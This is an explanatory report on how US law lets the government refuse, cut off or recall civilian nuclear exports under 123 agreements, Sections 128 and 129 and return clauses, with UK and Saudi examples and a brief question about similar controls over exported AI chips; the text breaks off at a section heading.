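# How the United States can cut off, suspend or take back nuclear exports, and whether the same could work for AI chips

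## What is nuclear cooperation, and by what means can the United States end it?

Nuclear cooperation is civilian nuclear trade under an agreement between governments. One country sells another reactors, reactor parts and fuel, and the buyer accepts conditions meant to keep them out of weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States must normally have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the buyer's government before a US company can ship a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel. This is called a 123 agreement, after the section of the Act that sets its terms. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, last updated in July 2025, lists 26 in force, covering 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs.

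The conditions exist because much of this technology can be used to run a power station or build a bomb. Koplow's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* calls such fuels, facilities and components "dual capable".

### One batch of fuel

Fuel for an ordinary power reactor, the kind that uses plain water, starts as uranium ore. A mill grinds the ore and leaches out the uranium, producing a powder. Only about 0.7 percent of that uranium is uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. In this state, the material can't be used in the reactor or in a bomb. Many countries mine uranium, so a customer refused by one ore seller will probably buy from another.

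The next step is enrichment. A plant converts the uranium to a gas and spins it in centrifuges until the share of uranium-235 reaches 3 to 5 percent, which is enough for the reactor. The same type of machine can enrich uranium to around 90 percent, which is weapons material. Few countries own such plants, and suppliers have the most leverage at this step. According to *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, by the Congressional Research Service (the research arm of Congress), the United States was the only supplier of enriched uranium outside the communist world until European plants opened in the late 1970s. By December 2014, when the Service published that account, the US share of world enrichment capacity had fallen to 7 percent, all of it in a single plant belonging to the European consortium Urenco. That figure is old, but the decline matters here because Congress wrote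 most of the powers described below in 1978, just as the near-monopoly behind them was ending.

A fabricator then presses the enriched uranium into pellets, seals them in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies that fit one reactor design. This gives the supplier a second source of leverage, because a utility cannot load another maker's assemblies without considerable testing and licensing.

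A supplier has less leverage once its fuel is in the reactor. Fuel stays in the core for several years, and operators replace only part of it every year or two. If the supplier stops shipping, the reactor can keep running for a while. The pressure on the customer grows as the next refueling approaches, though fuel in storage can delay it.

In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so the buyer gets a weapons-usable material that nobody shipped. When operators remove the spent fuel, roughly 1 percent of it is plutonium, or about ten kilograms per tonne. The plutonium is mixed with waste so radioactive that nobody can use it directly. Extracting it requires reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. The separated plutonium can then be used as fuel in certain reactors or in a weapon. The Congressional Research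 Service notes that most specialists regard obtaining weapons-usable material as the hardest part of building a bomb.

By this last stage the supplier has nothing left to withhold for that batch, but it can have the buyer's promises not to reprocess the material without permission, to keep it under inspection, and in some circumstances to give it back. To be of much use, those promises must cover the plutonium as well as the original shipment, so US law also covers material "produced through the use" of American exports. That wording includes plutonium from a US-supplied reactor even if the uranium came from somewhere else.

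### Safeguards and the two classes of state

The inspection regime is called safeguards. Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check those accounts against what they can count and measure, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Safeguards can reveal that material has gone missing, but they cannot stop a government from taking it.

Safeguards vary in scope. A country may accept inspection only of particular imported items, which leaves it free to run an uninspected plant next door with its own material. Under full-scope safeguards, the IAEA covers all nuclear material in all of the country's peaceful activities, whatever its origin. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 2014, no country with full-scope safeguards and in good standing with the IAEA had used its declared facilities to make weapons material. That finding covers only declared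 facilities, and several states that acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology did so in secret.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 determines which countries must accept full-scope safeguards. Members that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 are nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which must forgo nuclear weapons and accept full-scope safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. US export law applies the treaty's categories to non-members too, so it treats India as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and has had an arsenal for decades. Congress had to pass a special law, the Henry J. Hyde Act of 2006, to exempt nuclear cooperation with India from some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements,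 including full-scope safeguards.

### The agreement and the license

The State Department negotiates a 123 agreement, with technical help from the Department of Energy. Section 123, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, lists nine conditions that the agreement must contain, though some do not apply to nuclear-weapon states. The partner guarantees that it will not use anything it receives for explosives or any other military purpose. It agrees to ask the US government before it enriches or reprocesses the material or passes it to a third country. It accepts safeguards on the goods for as long as it holds them, even if the agreement has ended. A non-nuclear-weapon state must also keep full-scope safeguards as a condition of continued supply, and must give the United States the right to demand the goods back in certain circumstances.

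The agreement then goes to Congress for two review periods that total 90 days of continuous session. If it meets all nine conditions, it can take effect unless Congress passes a law to block it. If the president has exempted it from any condition, Congress must vote to approve it. Agreements usually last 30 years.

Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for members of Congress, that nuclear cooperation agreements authorize cooperation but do not guarantee that any will take place. China is the clearest example. Congress approved an agreement with Beijing in 1985 but barred all licenses under it until the president certified that China would use the goods only for peaceful purposes. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and trade under the agreement could begin that March, more than twelve years after approval.

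Each export needs its own license or other authorization before it can leave the country. The exporter applies for a license to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that also licenses American reactors. The Commission cannot issue the license until the State Department has reported the executive branch's judgment that the export will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", in the words of Section 126 in the U.S. Code. That judgment is due within sixty days unless the Secretary of State allows more time. The Commission then checks the export against criteria that largely repeat the conditions of the agreement: safeguards, no explosive use, physical protection against theft, and no retransfer or reprocessing without US consent. For exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, it also checks that full-scope safeguards are in place at the time of export.

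The Commission is independent, but it must grant the license if every legal requirement is met. If it finds that it cannot grant it, or takes too long to decide, the president may authorize the export by executive order, subject to review by Congress.

### What Congress added in 1978

Most of these rules date from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on March 10, 1978. In the Act's opening policy statement, Congress cited "recent events" as the reason for urgency without naming a country, but the event that mattered most was India's nuclear test of May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use these supplies peacefully, but the terms provided for no effective inspection, and India maintained that a "peaceful" explosion did not break its promise. At the time,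 American law did not automatically penalize a nuclear test.

Congress addressed each of those gaps in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*. The act added a ban on any nuclear explosive device, whatever its stated purpose, to the export criteria and to the required terms of new agreements. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with a grace period of roughly two years so that existing customers could adjust. It required new agreements with those states to include the right of return. It also added Section 129, which ends nuclear exports to a country once the president finds that it has done one of several listed things, such as conducting a nuclear test.

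In the same statute, Congress declared that the United States would provide a reliable supply of fuel to countries whose policies help prevent proliferation. It also asked the president to propose a stockpile of enriched uranium to keep those countries' reactors running if their supply failed. This promise was in tension with the Act's new grounds for stopping supply, several of which depended on what a foreign utility's government did rather than on anything the utility could control. Carter (1978), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law*, conceded that the law might require "adjustments by our friends abroad" and predicted that they would come to accept it.

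### Four separate powers

American law provides at least four ways to cut off a nuclear partner, which differ in who decides and what effect they have.

| Power | Who decides | What sets it off | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or suspending a license | The NRC, after the executive branch gives its judgment | The export fails a legal criterion, or the executive branch will not clear it on security grounds | Future deliveries under that license |
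| Section 129 cutoff | The president, by a formal finding | A nuclear test by a non-nuclear-weapon state, a serious breach of safeguards or of the agreement, or another listed act | All future nuclear exports to that country; nothing already delivered |
| Suspending or terminating the agreement | Either government, under the agreement's terms; Congress can also suspend cooperation by law | Depends on the agreement | Future deliveries; safeguards continue on goods already abroad |
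| Right of return | The US government | The partner tests a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates an IAEA safeguards agreement | Goods already abroad, and plutonium made with them |

The first power, suspending or revoking an export license, is the most routine. A license covers only the act of exporting, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms*, and each specific license has an expiration date. The NRC can suspend or revoke a license for any condition that would have justified refusing it. The NRC's *Revocation, suspension, and modification* entitles the licensee to written reasons and a hearing beforehand, unless defense or public safety requires faster action. Revoking a license has no effect on cargo that has already shipped.

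The Section 129 cutoff is wider, since it stops every license for a country at once. It requires a presidential finding, but the president can then issue a waiver, a determination that exports may continue because stopping them would do more harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports* tells the Commission to issue no licenses for that country after a finding, and to resume after a waiver if the other legal requirements are met. A cutoff does not end the 123 agreement, which can stay in force for years without any exports under it.

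Ending the agreement is a more serious diplomatic step than a cutoff, but it may change less in practice. Without an agreement, the Commission has no legal basis to license exports of reactors or fuel, so these major exports stop. The partner keeps what it has already received, and its safeguards guarantee still applies after the agreement ends.

Only the right of return applies to goods already delivered, and its statutory triggers are narrower than those for a cutoff. If a partner stays in the safeguards system but hides material from inspectors, the president can stop exports under Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires only a material violation of a safeguards agreement. Section 123 requires cooperation agreements to give the United States a right of return only if the partner explodes a nuclear device or terminates or abrogates its safeguards agreement. Individual agreements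 can add other triggers.

A return is also harder to carry out than a license refusal or a cutoff, which the United States can do alone by not shipping. For a return, the other government has to load highly radioactive fuel into casks and let it leave, and by then that government will have tested a bomb or stopped accepting inspections. Section 123 gives the United States the right to ask for a return but no means of enforcing it.

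How often did American officials use these powers, and what did their partners do when fuel stopped coming or seemed about to stop? American firms now also sell advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, to data centers abroad. Once installed, these chips pose the same difficulty as delivered fuel. Could the United States hold comparable rights over them, and would a buyer believe that it might use those rights?

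## What triggers a cutoff under Section 129, and how can a president avoid one?

Section 129 bars nuclear exports to a country that does any of seven listed things, but only once the president finds that the country did one of them. He can then waive the bar. The penalty sounds automatic because Congress titled the section "Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports" and wrote that no nuclear goods "shall be exported" to such a country. The section appears as Section 2158 in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

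A Section 129 cutoff covers "nuclear materials and equipment" and "sensitive nuclear technology", which Congress defined in the 1978 Act. Materials and equipment include uranium ore, enriched uranium, plutonium, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and components that matter for making nuclear explosives. Sensitive nuclear technology is unpublished information important to building or running plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make heavy water (which some reactors use instead of ordinary water).

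### Four triggers for non-nuclear-weapon states

The first trigger applies when a non-nuclear-weapon state has "detonated a nuclear explosive device", so a test by Russia or China would not set it off. Congress set no minimum size and made no exception for peaceful explosions, although India had called its 1974 test peaceful.

The next trigger is a country having "terminated or abrogated IAEA safeguards". A government might terminate safeguards lawfully, for instance by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty under its withdrawal procedure, or abrogate them by expelling the inspectors and ignoring the agreement. Either is enough, so a country can lose American supply without violating any agreement.

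A country that stays in the safeguards system can still lose US nuclear exports if it has "materially violated" its safeguards agreement. Section 129 doesn't define "materially". A report filed two weeks late presumably wouldn't qualify and a hidden stock of plutonium presumably would, but a president has considerable discretion over cases in between. The section doesn't make his finding depend on a ruling by the IAEA, so he can act before the agency's governing board does, or decline to act after the board has found a violation.

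The last of the four triggers covers weapons work short of a test. It applies when a country has engaged in activities that involve uranium, thorium or plutonium and have "direct significance" for making or acquiring a nuclear explosive, and has failed to take steps that represent, "in the President's judgment", sufficient progress toward ending them. This trigger can reach a country that has no safeguards on the plant in question and so has no safeguards agreement to violate. Because the activity must involve nuclear material, designing a warhead on paper, or testing conventional explosives for one, does not obviously count. A country can also avoid this trigger before it has ended the work, if the president judges its progress sufficient.

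### Three triggers for any country

The remaining triggers apply to "any nation or group of nations". This includes the nuclear-weapon states and bodies such as Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own agreement with the United States.

One trigger is a material violation of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Congress extended this to material violations of the supply terms for goods provided outside such an agreement. A country that reprocessed American fuel without permission could trigger a cutoff even if IAEA inspectors monitored the whole operation and accounted for all the material.

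Another trigger is helping someone else toward a bomb. The country must have "assisted, encouraged, or induced" a non-nuclear-weapon state to do weapons-related work with nuclear material, and must have failed to make what the president considers sufficient progress toward ending that help. The United States could therefore cut off China for what a Chinese company's customer was doing with Chinese help.

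The final trigger is an agreement, made after March 10, 1978, to transfer reprocessing equipment, materials or technology to the "sovereign control" of a non-nuclear-weapon state. The cutoff applies to the seller, and signing the agreement is enough to trigger it, even if nothing ever ships. Congress exempted transfers connected with an international fuel cycle evaluation in which the United States takes part (the 1978 Act told the president to invite other countries to one) and transfers under later international arrangements that the United States has joined. There is no matching trigger for enrichment plants, although enrichment is the other main route to weapons material. To act against a seller of enrichment equipment under Section 129, a president would have to show that the sale helped weapons-related work. Separate laws, the Symington and Glenn amendments, restrict foreign aid to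 countries that trade in enrichment or reprocessing technology.

### The president's finding

Section 129 does not stop exports to a country until the country is "found by the President" to have met one of the seven triggers. Congress set no deadline or standard of proof for that finding, and no event, such as an IAEA report or a vote in Congress, obliges the president to decide. Under Executive Order 12058, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2014), the Secretary of State prepares "timely information and recommendations" for the president, who does not have to follow the recommendations or respond to them.

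The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot make the finding itself. Its rule, 10 CFR 110.46, repeats the seven triggers almost word for word and makes each depend on the president. FindLaw's copy of the rule exempts "byproduct material", which in plain terms means radioactive by-products of reactors, such as many of the isotopes that hospitals use. So during a cutoff, a country's hospitals could probably keep importing these isotopes from the United States, although its power companies could not import American fuel.

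The statute bars the export itself, while the rule stops only new licenses, so they also differ on licenses the Commission has already issued. The statute bars exporting fuel that is waiting on a dock under a license granted last year, but the rule does not cover that case. The Commission could stop the shipment by using its general power to suspend licenses.

Congress limited findings to conduct after March 10, 1978, the date of the Act, so Section 129 covers India's 1998 tests but not its 1974 test. Conduct after that date never becomes too old to count, so conduct from 1980 could in principle support a finding today. Congress also provided no way for a finding to expire or for a country to earn its removal. A government that has been doing weapons work, or helping others do it, can remove one of the conditions for the bar by making progress toward stopping. But a government that has tested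 a bomb can regain American supply under Section 129 only through a waiver, because it cannot undo the test.

### The waiver

To keep exports going, the president must determine that stopping them would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives or would "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security".

The argument for the first ground can be a serious one, even though the country has just done something that Congress regarded as a proliferation danger. For example, a government that has violated its safeguards agreement might offer to let inspectors into the suspect site if its reactor fuel keeps arriving. If Washington stops the fuel, the government may withdraw the offer, expel the inspectors and buy elsewhere. A president could reasonably conclude that the cutoff would leave him knowing less about the country's program and with less influence over it.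 The weakness of this argument is that nearly every violator can make it, and a country can strengthen the case for a waiver by threatening to do more if supply stops.

The second ground, common defense and security, could cover an ally whose bases or intelligence the United States needs. Neither ground mentions lost sales, or good relations with the country for their own sake. Congress could have written a broader ground, as it did in Section 128, described below, where "foreign policy interests" can justify reopening trade after Congress has blocked it. Still, the president decides whether the standard in Section 129 is met, and the section's only check on his reasoning is review by Congress.

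To waive a cutoff, the president must send Congress his determination and a report giving his reasons. The waiver cannot take effect until sixty days of "continuous session" have passed. Kerr and Nikitin explain that this count includes weekends but leaves out days on which either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a resolution authorizing the break. If Congress ends its annual session before the sixty days are up, the count for a Section 129 waiver starts again from zero, whereas the count for a new cooperation agreement restarts only at the end of a two-year Congress. A president who sends a waiver in late November may therefore have to wait until March. In the meantime, the finding is in force and exports stop. To avoid any interruption, he would have to start the sixty days before making the finding, which the section neither provides for nor clearly rules out.

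### How Congress lost its veto

Under the 1978 version of Section 129, Congress could block a waiver by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president, so the president could not veto it.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision, in that case a decision not to deport an immigrant. The Court held that Congress can change the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto.

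Section 129 originally let Congress block a waiver by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. After *Chadha*, a court would probably not have upheld that veto, but it stayed in the text for twenty-five years. Congress replaced it in October 2008, in the same law that approved the nuclear agreement with India. A waiver now fails only if, within the sixty days, Congress "adopts, and there is enacted, a joint resolution" against it. A joint resolution goes to the president like an ordinary bill. Since he issued the waiver, he can be expected to veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him. If everyone votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, where 51 and 218 would have been enough before *Chadha*.

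The timetable is another obstacle. According to the U.S. Code's *Congressional review procedures*, a committee can hold a joint resolution for up to 45 days after its introduction. Congressional leaders must introduce the resolution the same day the president submits a new cooperation agreement, but for a Section 129 waiver, a member has to choose to introduce one. Once the resolution leaves committee, it gets expedited treatment in the Senate, but a quick vote in the House depends on the Rules Committee proposing one. If the committees use all their time, at most fifteen days remain for two floor votes, the president's decision and two override votes. The president can use most of those days, because the Constitution gives him ten, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto.

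The review procedures still require committees to report a concurrent resolution on Section 129 waivers, even though such a resolution has had no power to stop a waiver since the 2008 amendment.

Congress can pass a separate law to end exports to a country before or after the sixty days run out, but the president can veto that too.

### States that sponsor terrorism

In 2005 Congress added a second bar to Section 129. It applies to any country whose government the Secretary of State has identified as a state sponsor of terrorism, and it doesn't require the president to find any nuclear misconduct.

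This bar is broader than the original one. Unlike the main rule of Section 129, it names nuclear-related goods on the Commerce Department's control list and technical assistance that the Department of Energy authorizes, which Kerr and Nikitin describe as mostly designs, training and other services. Congress also barred indirect transfers through other countries, and applied the new bar to exports that had been approved but not yet transferred when the law took effect on August 8, 2005. It exempted radiation detectors, seals, cameras and other monitoring equipment, along with equipment for safely storing or removing hazardous material, unless the items could be used to design or build reactors or weapons.

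The president can waive this bar as well, under a different test. He must certify to Congress that the waiver will not increase the risk that the country will acquire nuclear weapons, their materials or components, or nuclear reactors. One of four further conditions must also hold:

- the government has not willfully aided nuclear proliferation to individuals or groups in the past twelve months;
- it has given adequate and verifiable assurances that it will stop supporting terrorism;
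- the waiver is in the vital national security interest of the United States;
- the waiver is essential to deal with a serious radiological hazard in the country.

This waiver has no sixty-day wait and no disapproval procedure. But the required certification makes it a poor tool for ordinary trade, because it is hard to see how a president could sell a country a reactor while certifying that the sale would not make the country more likely to acquire one.

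### Section 128, which requires no misconduct

A country can also lose American supply without doing anything new. Section 128 requires full-scope safeguards, and a non-nuclear-weapon state with even one uninspected peaceful nuclear plant fails that condition, even if it has kept every agreement it signed. This is how the 1978 Act came to apply to India.

The two sections also differ in what happens if the president does nothing. Under Section 129, trade continues, but under Section 128, trade with a country that lacks full-scope safeguards stops. This difference matters a great deal when the decision is awkward.

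The standard for a Section 128 waiver is the same as for Section 129, but Congress reviews the exports that follow more closely. The president must submit the first export license for reactors or fuel to Congress for sixty days. If Congress does not object, exports can go ahead, but the president must submit a license again after each twelve months. If Congress objects, exports stop for the rest of that two-year Congress unless the country accepts full-scope safeguards, or the president reports significant progress or an overriding foreign policy interest and Congress does not reject that report. Section 129 has no annual review, so one successful waiver can last indefinitely.

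Congress did not update this section in 2008, so the objection still takes the form of a concurrent resolution. Kerr and Nikitin point out that using one to block an export could invite a legal challenge after *Chadha*, and that Congress could pass a joint resolution or a bill instead.

### An invented case

Norvia, an imaginary non-nuclear-weapon state, has full-scope safeguards and a power reactor that runs on American fuel. In January, IAEA inspectors find that seals on a spent-fuel store are broken and four fuel assemblies are missing. Norvia's government blames a bookkeeping error.

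Inspectors noticed Norvia's apparent violation. If nobody had, the cutoff could have failed at this first step. The Secretary of State now recommends a finding that Norvia materially violated its safeguards agreement. The president can avoid making that finding in three ways. He can accept the explanation that it was a bookkeeping error. He can accept that Norvia broke the agreement but judge the violation too minor to be material. Or he can announce that talks are under way and put off a decision for as long as he likes. In all three cases, fuel exports continue and Congress has no waiver to vote on.

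Suppose the president does make the finding, on March 2, and exports stop. Norvia then offers to let inspectors search two military sites if supply resumes, and on March 9 the president sends Congress a waiver. Neither chamber takes a long break, so the sixty-day review period ends on May 8.

Opponents introduce a joint resolution of disapproval on March 12. If the committees don't act on it, they lose control of it on April 26. Both houses then pass it by April 30. The president has ten days to sign or veto it, which takes him past the end of the sixty-day period on May 8, even if Sundays count. If he does neither before then, the waiver takes effect.

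If the committees move faster, both houses might pass the resolution by April 1, with 60 votes in the Senate and 250 in the House. In 1978 that would have blocked the waiver. Today the president could veto the resolution on April 10, leaving its supporters four weeks to find the seven more senators and forty more representatives needed to override the veto. If they fell short, the waiver would take effect.

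Exports to Norvia have been stopped for just over two months. If the utility's next fuel delivery was due in September, the stoppage has not affected its fuel supply.

The waiver removes only the Section 129 bar. The Commission must still apply its ordinary criteria to the September shipment, including whether IAEA safeguards cover all of Norvia's peaceful nuclear activities at the time of export. Because four assemblies are still missing, the Commission could find that they do not. If it refuses the license on that ground, the president can authorize the shipment by executive order, using the same "seriously prejudicial" standard, and send that order to Congress for another sixty days.

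## What do the agreements say about suspension, termination and return?

Norvia, the imaginary country with four missing fuel assemblies, still holds the rest of its American fuel. A cutoff would not recover that fuel. The United States also could not demand it back under the right of return that Section 123 requires, because Norvia has not tested a bomb and its safeguards agreement is still in force.

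### The statutory minimum

Only two of the seven triggers for a Section 129 cutoff, a nuclear test and the ending of safeguards, have counterparts in the right to demand the return of exports. In the other five cases, including a material violation of safeguards, the statute gives the United States no claim to what it has already delivered.

Under the U.S. Code, the return right arises when a partner "terminates or abrogates" a safeguards agreement. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, describes the right more broadly in its guide to Section 123, as arising when a partner "violates" a safeguards agreement. Under the statutory wording, a government that obstructs inspectors for years without renouncing its safeguards agreement keeps its American fuel, unless its own cooperation agreement has a wider return clause. This gives the government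 a reason not to renounce the safeguards agreement.

Under the statute, any nuclear explosion by the partner gives the United States the right to demand return, even if the device contained no American material. The right covers all of the partner's American supplies and the plutonium made with them, whether or not they contributed to the bomb.

The return right does not cover sensitive nuclear technology, although Congress included it in the neighboring condition that forbids explosive and military use. Congress presumably left it out of the return clause because engineers would still remember what was in the drawings after their country handed them back.

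Congress exempted agreements with nuclear-weapon states and certain military cooperation agreements from the return requirement. Negotiators can also go further than the minimum, as they did in Article 14 of the 2007 agreement with India, which ties return to the end of cooperation.

The survival rule is stricter. It keeps the partner's guarantee of safeguards in force even if the agreement "is terminated or suspended for any reason", and the guarantee also covers special nuclear material used in American goods or made with them. A partner therefore cannot end inspection of its American fuel by leaving the agreement, and the United States cannot accidentally release the partner from inspection by suspending or terminating it.

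But this guarantee covers less than the partner had to accept while trade continued. Section 123 makes full-scope safeguards a condition of "continued United States nuclear supply". Once supply ends, that condition no longer applies, and the statute requires safeguards only on the American goods. This may not matter much for a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the treaty separately requires full-scope safeguards. It would matter for a country that had left the treaty, which could then run an uninspected plant on its own uranium without breaking the guarantee.

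### How one agreement fills in the details

Section 123 leaves the two governments to settle in their agreement how to carry out a return, how long they must talk first, and who pays. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement for Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018) is the text that British ministers put before Parliament after signing it with the United States in May 2018. Britain needed its own agreement because it was leaving Euratom, whose 1996 agreement with the United States had covered British nuclear trade.

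Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, so American law did not require a right of return. The negotiators included one anyway and made it mutual, so Britain could demand material back from the United States on the same grounds.

| | Minimum under Section 123 for a non-nuclear-weapon state | United Kingdom, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping cooperation | Loss of full-scope safeguards | Failure to comply with the articles on storage, retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment, security, peaceful use or safeguards; also either ground for return |
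| Grounds for return | Any nuclear detonation; terminating or abrogating an IAEA safeguards agreement | A detonation that uses supplied material or material made with supplied goods; ending IAEA safeguards without an agreed replacement |
| Notice and consultation | None specified | Consultation before stopping cooperation or demanding return; one year's written notice to terminate |
| What can be recalled | Supplied nuclear materials and equipment, and special nuclear material made with them | Supplied material, equipment, components and sensitive facilities, and material used in them or made with them |
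| Who pays | Not specified | The government demanding the return pays fair market value after removal |
| What survives | Safeguards on the goods and on special nuclear material used in or made with them | All six articles named in the first row, but not the article on return |

Both British grounds for return are weaker than the statutory ones. If Britain tested a warhead made entirely from its own plutonium, the United States would have no right to anything back, which makes sense between two countries with nuclear arsenals. The safeguards ground has an exception for replacement arrangements, which also suited Britain. It was about to swap its arrangement with the IAEA and Euratom for one with the IAEA alone, and without the exception that step might have seemed to trigger the right of return. A non-nuclear-weapon state could not get either concession unless the president exempted its agreement.

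The ground for stopping cooperation, on the other hand, is wider than in Section 129. Either government may stop if the other "does not comply" with any of the six articles, and the text does not require the breach to be material. For example, each government must keep a list of the places where it stores separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium covered by the agreement. If Britain stored such plutonium at an unlisted site, the United States could in principle stop cooperating, although a president might well think the lapse too small for a Section 129 finding. Stopping under the agreement is optional, whereas a finding would require the president to stop cooperation unless he issued a waiver.

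Before either government can act on a breach, the two must consult on whether corrective measures are needed and how long those should take. The article sets no deadline for these talks, although the same agreement gives the parties 90 days to hold consultations about storage. A government that wanted to avoid stopping cooperation could therefore keep talking. The article also doesn't require the talks to succeed, so a government that wanted to stop could hold a meeting, fail to reach agreement and go ahead.

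A demand for return is harder to enforce, because the two governments must "determine jointly" how much has to go back. The partner can delay the return by disputing the amount, and it can refuse arbitration, which requires both governments' consent.

The agreement has no separate procedure for suspension. Stopping cooperation has the same effect, because the agreement remains in force and trade can resume without a new vote in Congress. Either government can also terminate the agreement on one year's written notice, without giving a reason.

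The survival clause goes further than the statute requires. After termination, Britain would still need American consent to pass supplied goods to another country, and could still reprocess American fuel only on the agreed terms. These duties last until the goods leave British control, or until the two governments agree that the material is no longer usable or has become "practically irrecoverable". If IAEA safeguards lapse, the United States can review the design of facilities, demand records and send its own inspectors. These fallback rights also survive termination.

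However, the article on return is not among those that survive the agreement's end. On a plain reading, a government can no longer use the agreement to demand anything back once it ends. A president who wanted the material returned would therefore have to demand it before terminating the agreement, even though termination might seem the obvious first step in a crisis.

Older goods stay under control when a new agreement replaces the old one, unlike when an agreement ends. Once the two governments had listed the American material and equipment that Britain already held under the Euratom agreement in a joint inventory, the 2018 agreement covered those items as if they had arrived under it.

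### Enrichment terms decide what counts as a breach

The terms on enrichment and reprocessing have varied between agreements, according to the Arms Control Association, so one government can break its agreement by doing something that another government's agreement expressly allows.

| Partner | Terms on enrichment and reprocessing |
|---|---|
| Japan (1988) | US consent in advance to reprocess spent fuel from the civilian power program |
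| United Arab Emirates (2009) | A permanent promise to do neither |
| South Korea (2015) | Enrichment below 20 percent possible if a joint high-level commission agrees |
| United Kingdom (2018) | Consent in advance to reprocess at listed plants and to enrich up to 20 percent |
| Saudi Arabia (2026) | Enrichment possible by written agreement after a two-year joint study |

The Emirati promise has become known in Washington as the "gold standard". The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich uranium under inspection, so if the Emirates built a small enrichment plant, used only their own uranium and let IAEA inspectors in, they would break their promise to the United States without breaking any safeguards rule. The president could find a material violation of the cooperation agreement and stop exports under Section 129. The statute would not entitle him to recall anything, because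 the Emirates would have neither tested a nuclear device nor ended safeguards. Any right of recall would have to come from the return clause that the two governments negotiated.

When American negotiators moved away from these terms, they left presidents with less ground for calling a new enrichment plant a violation. If a partner may enrich with permission, the two governments can argue over whether that permission covered the plant.

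### The Saudi agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia wanted the option to enrich, and talks went on for more than a decade. The U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent the text to Congress on August 24. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it runs for 30 years. The administration presented it as meeting all nine conditions of Section 123, so it could take effect after the usual 90-day review unless Congress blocked it. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on December 3, Nour Eid of the Arab Gulf States Institute expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. She said the new Congress, in which Democrats had won both chambers, could still make it difficult to carry out.

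An agreement without an exemption must contain the statutory right of return, so the United States must be able to demand its goods back if Saudi Arabia tests a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards. That right could matter in practice, because in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that Saudi Arabia did not want a bomb but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built one.

Cases short of a nuclear test are harder. Most recent partners have accepted the Additional Protocol, an optional IAEA agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them ask to visit places a government has not declared. Saudi Arabia refused it. The United States and Saudi Arabia instead negotiated a separate safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would apply at the sites where American and Saudi organizations work together. Inspectors could visit those sites on 24 hours' notice, or two hours'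 if they were already there. If a visit left a question unanswered, the two governments would "immediately consult" with the IAEA about what to do next.

Because the IAEA would apply this second agreement, a Saudi decision to terminate it would arguably trigger the right of return, even if the country's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force. Refusing a single visit probably would not, because that would violate the agreement without terminating it. Inspectors might be unable to establish that suspicious work at a site outside the joint program broke either agreement. The Arms Control Association reads the new agreement as giving them no right to visit such a site.

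Nephew (2026) took a more favorable view in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, after the text was released. But the critics have the stronger argument on this one point. Both a cutoff and a return depend on someone establishing what happened, so limits on inspection weaken both, however well the clauses are drafted.

The joint study on enrichment would begin as soon as the agreement took effect. If it led to a plant in Saudi Arabia using American technology, the plant could enrich uranium to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a further study. Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even in this form. The Arms Control Association warns that if relations broke down, Saudi Arabia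 could seize the plant. A right of return would then be of little practical help, because Washington would have to ask the government that seized the plant to give it back.

The Wall Street Journal has also reported that, if the study goes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could build its own or turn to another supplier after ten years. Two side letters that may settle this remain classified. If the report is right, a Saudi plant built after the ten years without American goods might not breach any obligation, in which case the president could not use it as grounds for a cutoff.

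Trump has added a condition that is not in the text. *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress but says Riyadh must recognize* (Gardner, 2026), published by Reuters, reports that he said Saudi Arabia must recognize Israel. He can enforce this without a clause, because an agreement does not oblige the United States to approve any particular export. His administration can let the agreement take effect and then withhold the licenses. Saudi Arabia would have no breach to dispute, and no waiting period would apply. Withholding licenses is therefore more flexible than anything in the agreement, but also less predictable for a company planning to build a reactor there.

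### What the partner would have to load onto a ship

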